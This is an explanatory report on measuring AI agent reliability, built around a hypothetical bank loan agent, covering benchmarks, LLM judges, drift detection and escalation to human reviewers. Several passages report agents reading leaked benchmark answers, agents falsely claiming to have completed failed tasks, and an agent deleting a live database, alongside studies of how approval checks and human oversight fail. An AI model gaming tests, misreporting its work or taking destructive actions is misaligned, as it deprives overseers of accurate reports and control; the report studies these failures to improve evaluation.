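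Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The evidence supports a lag, but whether the gains are small depends on how they are measured. Between the least and the most reliable agent on the dashboard, accuracy rises from 17% to 75%, while overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87. The least reliable agent fails five tasks out of six but still scores 0.69, largely because it fails consistently and copes well with broken tools. This high starting point makes the gain look modest, but the shortfall from a perfect score falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

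The airline results also come from only 26 tasks, each run five times. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points if every run is independent and about 15 if all five runs of a task always have the same result, so a difference of a few points between models on this benchmark is little evidence that one is more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold might produce different results. They also chose the metrics and weights themselves. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher setting.

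They argue that their metrics could have given early warning of failures such as the Replit deletion. That is easier to argue in hindsight, because a test would have revealed the danger only if someone had thought to include a situation in which the agent might delete a live database.

### Results on newer models

The final version of the study added four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton, all four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, with small gains in reliability on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

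A more recent and simpler test, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%.

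Occasional slips could account for much of this fall, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four independent questions right only 89% of the time. The questions also overstate how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam tests single questions, and the model has no tools to use or database to change.

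Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. If the loan agent has to read photographed payslips, the bank should test that step separately, even if the agent handles typed figures almost perfectly.

### When the test is wrong

A precise score is no use if the answer key is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for those tasks lists incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Some tasks also requested actions that were impossible because the dates had already passed. *SEATauBench* notes that the latest versions of the airline and shop tasks include corrections, but older published scores still reflect the mistakes.

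Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on only the 26 sound tasks and compared them with results from the full set. Accuracy was considerably higher on the sound tasks. Calibration was also better, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency was not reliably better, which makes sense, since an agent that gives the same answer every time is consistent whether or not the key is correct.

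The bank should therefore have someone review every test case where the agent disagrees with the reference answer before counting it as an error. But reviewing only the disagreements would inflate the agent's score, because it would correct the wrong reference answers that lowered the score and miss those that raised it. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases where the agent and the reference answer agree.

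Agents can also find the answers to a test. While auditing their GAIA tests, Princeton researchers found that the reference answers were in files the agent could open, and that file names revealed which benchmark it was taking. Agents with web access often went straight to sites that had copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files, changed the file names and blocked common sites that host copies. The bank could easily make a similar mistake if it tests the agent on past applications while the credit-file tool still returns the loan officer's decision on each one. The agent can then score well by copying those decisions.

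Simulated customers can also make a test too easy. DeVries (2026), in *Production is the New Prototype*, reports a talk by Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose team tested an agent on customers played by a language model. The agent succeeded in 90% of the simulated conversations but performed poorly after launch. The simulated customers had been polite, patient and detailed, while real riders were impatient and often answered in one or two words. Lyft then trained a model on what its users had written and gave the simulated customers personas such as "Refund Seeker" and "AI Skeptic". These changes made the test harder and brought its results closer to those in live use. DeVries, whose consultancy sells help with building agents, heard this at a conference and gives no figure for live performance, so the size of the gap is unknown. The explanation is still convincing, because a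 language model asked to play a customer tends to write complete, cooperative sentences.

More simulated conversations would not have helped Lyft. With 10,000, the margin of error on that 90% would have been under one percentage point, but the test would still have covered the wrong customers. The bank can avoid part of this problem by testing its loan agent on applications exactly as people submitted them, including blank fields and answers such as "self emp, varies".

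### Will better models remove the problem?

One objection to this work on reliability is that it will soon be unnecessary. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. On this view, companies should wait for more accurate models instead of measuring how today's models vary.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks keep appearing as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect score can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

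The objection is stronger than this reply implies, because inconsistency has to shrink well before accuracy becomes perfect. If runs are independent, pass^4 cannot fall below average accuracy raised to the fourth power, and Agent B is at that minimum. The minimum is 41% for an agent that is right 80% of the time, 92% at 98% accuracy, and 99.6% at 99.9% accuracy. A loan agent with a short written policy may reach accuracy that high much sooner than an agent doing open-ended research.

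But the bank cannot know that its agent has reached 98% accuracy without testing it on sound cases. Even at 98%, an agent that handles 50,000 applications a year makes about 1,000 wrong decisions. The bank may correct many of these by running the agent several times if the errors are scattered. But if most of them fall on self-employed applicants, repeated runs will give the same wrong answer, and the bank will find the problem only by checking accuracy for that group separately.

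## How is accuracy measured once the agent is in use?

Once the loan agent handles real applications, the bank no longer has reference answers to score it against. To produce them for every application, loan officers would have to do all the work the agent was meant to take over. The bank therefore has to estimate accuracy from a small sample of checked decisions and from signals that are easier to collect, such as complaints, business figures and grades from an LLM judge.

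### Late and missing outcomes

Repayment, which seems the obvious test of a lending decision, takes months or years to become clear, and the bank sees it only for people who got a loan. Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses lending as an example and cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

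Suppose the agent advances 600 applicants and declines 400. All 600 get loans, and 570 repay. The bank can't tell from its records how many of the declined applicants would have repaid. The agent chose correctly 93% of the time if 40 of them would have, but only 67% of the time if 300 would have.

Lenders often fill this gap with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, for example by extrapolating from accepted ones. The estimates are weakest for applicants unlike anyone the bank has accepted. Similarly, treatment decisions in medicine can leave a patient's chance of recovery unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for those patients, but scores them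 separately from patients with observed outcomes. The bank should likewise keep guesses separate from observed repayments.

The bank can check whether the agent followed its policy without repayment data, which is mainly useful for testing the policy itself. If the agent had advanced Dana Reed's application, the decision would have broken the rule about income gaps even if she had repaid in full. A loan officer with her file could see that the same day, and could check a declined application just as quickly.

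### Expert review and its limits

The most direct way to measure live accuracy is to have loan officers review a random sample of the agent's decisions, including declines. They should decide each case before seeing what the agent did, so that its decision doesn't influence theirs. Margins of error are the same as in a test before launch, so a sample of 200 decisions has a margin of about ±5.5 points at 80% accuracy.

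Reviewers also miss errors. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, but only eight conversations were on both lists. They still agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, because neither found a defect in most of the conversations.

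Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce, here 74%:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the bank's officers agreed no better than this, the bank would need two reviewers per case and a way to settle their disagreements.

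### Complaints, reversals and A/B tests

Complaints and reversals are easy to count, but they can miss wrongful declines. When the loan agent wrongly advances an applicant, an officer in the normal approval process may notice and reverse the decision. Wrongful declines never reach that officer, and applicants may not challenge them, so an agent that declined more people would have fewer decisions reversed and appear to improve.

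A/B tests show whether a new version changes results for real customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. Each new version of its card-delivery agent started with 1% of traffic. The team compared customer satisfaction and the self-service rate (the share of customers who got help without a person). Satisfaction with the agent eventually rose by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29. The original version could only search help articles or transfer the customer, so part of the gain came from giving the agent tools to act.

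Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can usually improve satisfaction by transferring hard cases to people, but doing so reduces self-service. Satisfaction would be a poor measure for the loan agent anyway, because an agent that advanced everyone would please applicants. The bank could instead run two versions of the agent on randomly assigned applications and have officers review a sample from each.

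### What counts as a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" from its customer-service agent, Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". A reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough for a confirmed resolution. Intercom records an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence.

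Intercom sensibly does not count a resolution if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored. It also deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But if a customer gets an answer, becomes frustrated and leaves, Intercom still counts a resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

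Some of Intercom's customers dispute these assumptions. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, bosbeest asked why a staff member would step into a conversation if not to solve the customer's problem. Intercom replied that a conversation can still count as a resolution if staff reply after Fin's answer, correcting what it had said at an event.

An answer can also be wrong without the customer noticing. Jake Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot and bought his tickets, so that conversation would probably have counted as a success under Intercom's definition. The definition would be useless for measuring the loan agent's accuracy, because most wrongful declines would count as resolved if the applicant said nothing for a day. It may be reasonable for billing, since Intercom can apply it to every conversation without knowing the right answer.

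### How a company builds an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade far more decisions than loan officers could. Nubank built its judges from labelled examples, using a few hundred or fewer for some criteria and more than 800 for others. Three analysts marked each example as a pass or a fail and explained why, and the majority vote set the label. The team used 70% of the examples to develop each judge's instructions and held back 30% to test the judge. A stronger model used the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations to propose better instructions.

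Accuracy on the four criteria with published results ranged from 58% to 78% with short handwritten instructions, and from 73% to 89% with improved instructions. These figures are uncertain. The 89%, for example, came from a set of 90 examples, of which about 27 were used for testing. The judge got about 24 of those right, while always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of error of zero, but this only means that the judge was equally accurate on repeated runs. A different 27 examples could easily have changed the score by ten points.

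Versions of the card-delivery agent that the judges scored higher also tended to satisfy customers more. This is some evidence that the judges are accurate, but later versions also gained new abilities, which could have raised both scores even if the judges were not very accurate.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends giving human reviewers and the judge the same instructions and questions, and having people settle disagreements between them, since the human label may be wrong. It also calls for regular human audits after launch. The bank should check its two numerical rules with ordinary code, because a program can compare two incomes, such as Reed's, on every application without a judge's errors. It could reserve the judge for questions such as whether the agent read an unusual payslip correctly.

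### Where judges go wrong

A model used to judge other models' output can agree with experts most of the time and still miss most mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

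Other judges are too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested language-model judges on web agents. When the judges reported a success, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of real successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy of 88% to 95% for the best judges on four sets of phone tasks, though those judges could still miss a completed task when the change was not visible on screen. The bank therefore has to measure both false reports of success and missed successes on its own decisions.

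Agents can also mislead a judge by claiming success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench and found 616 in which the agent claimed to have completed a task that had failed. Advani used AUROC to measure how well five judges could tell these from real successes. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges gave higher completion scores to trajectories with confident closing messages, regardless of what had happened in the database.

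A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks. If staff reviewed the 10% of trajectories it scored as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the trajectories flagged by the classifier would be false alarms. Advani used wording to label the false successes, which could favour the classifier, but a version that did not use the closing message did almost as well. For the loan agent, checking the application's status in the database would be more reliable than either the classifier or the judge.

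A judge that spots problems is useless if the software doesn't use its findings. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the coffee agent, the automatic check flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the judge's findings were recorded and used. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for problems with the order or its confirmation, so it recorded nearly all of them as faults of "brand voice", and the check that could fail a conversation did not use those scores.

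### Length, position and familiar style

Companies often ask a judge which of two answers is better, for example when comparing versions of an agent. The order of the answers can change the verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order and found that the smallest model they tested changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed 14.7%. Longer answers also have an advantage. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people called two answers equal but the judge chose one, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

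It is harder to establish that a judge prefers its own style, because answers from its own model family may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore uses pairs of answers that should tie. It subtracts the share of verdicts for the other family from the share for the judge's own, so a positive score suggests favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models that behave like them, so using a judge from another developer may not remove the problem.

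*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends having the judge make each comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, declaring a tie or asking a person. It also recommends giving the judge a reference answer where one exists. Order has no effect when the judge grades a single loan decision, but a long, fluent note could still lead the judge to pass a wrong decision.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took the majority vote of five runs of their smallest judge, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

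### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the bank knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the overall score. Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct decisions and 30% of wrong ones. If the agent's true accuracy is 80%, the judge passes

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

of all decisions. If accuracy falls to 60%, the judge passes 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 69%. The agent has become 20 points worse, but the score has dropped by only 13.

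Rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

true accuracy = (p − b) / (a − b)

Here p is the share of all decisions that the judge passes, a is the share of correct decisions it passes, and b is the share of wrong decisions it passes. A score of 82% gives (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 80%, and a score of 69% gives 60%. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

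The bank has to estimate a and b from decisions that its officers have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With n decisions graded by the judge, and m₁ correct and m₀ wrong decisions in the labelled set, the approximate standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + t²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)

where t is the corrected accuracy. If the judge grades 5,000 decisions and the officers have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the margin of error at 80% accuracy is about 6 points. Grading more decisions would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

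That is slightly worse than the 5.5-point margin from reviewing 200 random decisions without the judge. Finding 100 wrong decisions would also mean reviewing about 500 random ones, and those alone would give a margin of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar on real data. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, beat human review alone for the same number of labels, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. The bank would save work mainly by reusing its labelled set each month, which is safe only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

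### When the correction breaks down

The formula fails if the judge passes correct and wrong decisions equally often, because a − b is then zero, and it becomes unstable well before the difference reaches zero. For example, if a judge passes 96% of correct decisions and 75% of wrong ones, a − b is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in its overall score shifts the corrected accuracy by almost five points.

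An impossible result is another warning sign. In the bank's example, the formula would give an accuracy of 108% if the judge passed every decision. The bank should then suspect that the judge's error rates have changed or that its own estimates of them were poor. The coffee agent's automatic check gave no warnings, which was equally uninformative because no formula could recover the 23 defects from a count of zero.

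A judge's scores are most misleading when its error rates differ between the agents being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a margin of error that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge was much worse at identifying Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the margin of error was too wide to be useful.

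Fiedler prefers PPI++, a method that estimates accuracy from experts' labels for the model under test and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. Suppose officers find that 80% of 200 random decisions are correct, while the judge passes 84% of those 200 and 82% of all 5,000 decisions. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so PPI++ lowers the estimate by up to two points, and by less if the judge is poor. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

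Lee and colleagues object that this kind of method goes wrong when the share of correct decisions in the labelled set differs from the share in live use. Their own method still works in that case, but only if the judge's error rates stay constant. For the bank, PPI++ suits a fresh random sample of labelled decisions from the current agent, while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits an older labelled set with many wrong decisions, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

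### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the agent's accuracy over time. *State of AI Engineering*, a report based on data from customers of the monitoring company Datadog, notes that changes to a model, its prompt or the information it retrieves can alter failure rates without an obvious change to the code. More than 70% of these organisations used three or more models, so they have more versions to keep testing.

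When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer information before answering. GPT-4.1 had done this without being told to, but GPT-5 followed its instructions more literally. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then outperformed the old one on most criteria. The same fault could make the loan agent skip the income check. Gupta and colleagues say Nubank runs its full set of tests before every model change.

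The bank can check the agent's accuracy by replaying a fixed set of cases with reference answers before each change and at regular intervals. Suppose it replays 300 applications after a model update and finds that 18 decisions have changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by four percentage points. If the update had made no difference to accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The bank should investigate, although daily replays would produce a false alarm like this about every six or seven weeks.

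If the bank replays a case using the stored results from the agent's tools, any change in the decision must come from the model, the instructions or ordinary run-to-run variation. The replay can't detect a change in the tools themselves. Suppose the income-check tool starts counting transfers from savings as pay, and Reed's verified income rises from $3,100 to $3,900. The live agent would now advance her, but a replay with the stored $3,100 would still refer her. To catch such errors, the bank also needs to run a few test accounts with known incomes through the live tools.

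Replaying a fixed set of old cases cannot reveal a change in customers. If the agent is right on 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, its overall accuracy is 92.5% when one applicant in ten is self-employed. If that share rises to four in ten, accuracy falls to 85%, but replays of the old cases still give 92.5%. To detect this, the bank has to track who is applying and keep reviewing fresh random samples. It can add new kinds of applicant to the replay set, as long as it reports the original cases separately so that scores remain comparable.

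The judge can also drift. Yang and colleagues found that successive releases of the same model family were not reliably better judges, so a newer judge may change the agent's score without being more accurate. The bank should keep a set of old decisions with officers' labels and have the judge grade them again after every update. Because the decisions and labels stay the same, any shift in the grades beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the judge.

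## When should an agent pass a decision to a person?

The loan agent gets 80% of applications right, but measuring its accuracy does not stop it from wrongly declining the next applicant. To prevent such errors, the bank needs rules for which decisions take effect automatically and which go to a loan officer first. Passing a case from the agent to a person is called escalation.

### Rules that run before an action

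The simplest rules do not rely on the agent's judgement. Ordinary software between the agent and its tools checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. For the loan agent, this software could block any decision if the trace contains no income check. It could also change "advance" or "decline" to "refer" whenever the gap between stated and verified income exceeds the policy's 20% limit. Dana Reed's application would then reach a loan officer even if the agent overlooked the limit. The rule would not help if the income-check tool returned a wrong figure, and fixed rules like this cover only mistakes that someone at the bank foresaw.

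Limiting the amount an agent can handle without a person reduces the cost of mistakes nobody foresaw. The bank could let the agent advance loans of up to $10,000 and send larger ones to an officer. An agent that pays refunds also needs a limit on the daily total, because a thousand wrong refunds of $20 cost as much as one of $20,000.

Other limits depend on whether anyone can undo the action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a web agent that needs the user's approval before it does anything irreversible, such as paying for museum tickets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use an automated check to review actions in place of the user. Anthropic designed this check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude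 Code* (2026). After the check blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The loan agent's referrals are easy to undo, but a wrongly declined applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate before the bank corrects the mistake. The bank could hold each decline letter for a day, much as Railway now delays deletions, so that an officer has time to stop it.

The bank also has to decide what the officer can do with an escalated case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. A person can confirm a proposed action, or take control and change its details or add information. The officer handling Reed's case needs the second option, because someone has to ask Reed why the two incomes differ.

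### When is a review worth its cost?

To catch errors that no fixed rule covers, the bank can escalate decisions in which the agent has low confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting on its decision costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Escalation is cheaper when that exceeds the cost of a review, which means when

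p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $15 and an error costs $150, the bank should escalate whenever the agent is less than 90% likely to be right. The $150 should include the applicant's losses, because a wrongly declined applicant bears much of the cost. The threshold is much lower where reviews are expensive relative to errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, which gives a threshold of 36%.

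This formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If the bank's officers correct only 80% of the wrong decisions they see, a review saves $120 per error instead of $150, and the threshold falls to 87.5%. So the bank should escalate less when its reviewers are less reliable. The cost of a review also rises when officers are busy, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of escalation depend on the length of the queue.

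DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models make this trade-off sensibly on their own. They asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, including loan approvals, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, switched only at 91%.

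When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, its share of cost-optimal choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to work through the cost calculation, and it then chose almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

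These results suggest that the bank should have ordinary software compare the agent's confidence with the threshold, rather than ask the agent whether to escalate. The bank should first test the agent's stated confidence against its actual accuracy, since many agents are badly calibrated. If stated confidence is always ten points too high, a 90% threshold works like an 80% one. *LLM Performance Predictors* adds other signals, such as model-generated flags for missing evidence or for cases the policy does not cover. Both flags would apply to an application that gives income as "self emp, varies".

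### Choosing which cases to review

Suppose the agent decides 1,000 applications and gets 200 wrong, and the officers have time to review 300. The number of errors that remain depends on how many of the 200 are among the reviewed applications and how many of those the officers catch.

| Errors among the 300 | Share the officers correct | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 95% |
| 60 | 100% | 86% |
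| 150 | 80% | 92% |

A random 300 applications would contain about 60 errors, so the second row shows the bank's result if confidence scores didn't separate correct decisions from wrong ones. Choosing the cases well adds nine points for the same amount of work.

Officers can also change correct decisions into wrong ones. In the third row, 150 of the reviewed decisions were already correct. If the officers overturn 10% of those, they add 15 errors and final accuracy falls to 90.5%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of someone who works with AI should measure both whether the person catches errors and whether the person leaves correct output alone.

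### READY: testing the agent and its reviewers together

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a four-step procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy. Nearly all of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to companies that build AI. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

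1. Define success. Here the agent's verdict had to match the reference answer, which could be yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".
2. Choose the cheapest review policy that meets a target. The policy was a confidence threshold, and the researchers used half of the cases to find the one that needed the fewest reviews. They aimed five points above the target to leave a margin.
3. Freeze the policy.
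4. Test it on the other half of the cases. The system qualifies only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, reaches the target.

The formula for reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the policy accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. The lower bound on reliability had to reach 76%, so the estimates themselves were higher, at 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

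Two other systems show why the last step matters. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across its cases. This left so few possible thresholds that it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues did not have anyone review cases. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right, and the comparison depends heavily on that figure. The two systems would need people to review 27.2% and 25.6% of cases if reviewers were always right, but 68.8% and 41.6% if reviewers were right 80% of the time. Using one figure also assumes that every escalated case is equally easy for a person, although cases that are hard for an agent may well be harder for people too. The 76% accuracy target is also low.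 To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, partly because the assumed reviewers were only 90% accurate.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary benchmarks are not enough, and some of the same people built the benchmark used here. But the procedure is sound, and the bank could apply it to its own applications if it replaced the assumed 90% with its officers' measured accuracy.

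### How well do people catch an agent's errors?

Recent experiments suggest that 90% is optimistic when nothing warns the reviewer of a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

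Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of lending, the bank should prefer reviewers who know lending well to those who know the agent well.

Anthropic ran a larger test, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

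Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many safe commands the automated check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, 13.6% is so low that allowing for these limitations is unlikely to justify manual approval of routine commands.

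Experts in other fields also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

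The evidence closest to the loan agent's case comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so adding a loan officer is a poor remedy for a biased agent.

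### Which designs help?

One reasonably well-supported method is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). However, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that users rate such designs below ones that demand less effort. The bank's officers would also have to work through each escalated case themselves, so the method makes sense only if the agent escalates few applications.

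Explanations are less dependable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. A note that puts Reed's stated income of $4,000 beside her pay deposits of $3,100 meets that condition, unlike a fluent paragraph about her "overall financial profile".

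Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how to make an agent's work easier to check. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary step-by-step display. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A group of 12 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the bank should not assume that officers who work faster with a new screen are also catching more errors.

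Simpler changes can remove obstacles to careful review:

- **Make correcting as easy as approving.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.
- **Show the effect of an action.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, approval was automatic, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts.
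- **Ask about whole plans.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, so greater attention may explain only part of the difference.

The effect of a reminder that the agent can fail may wear off quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

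### Safeguard or formality?

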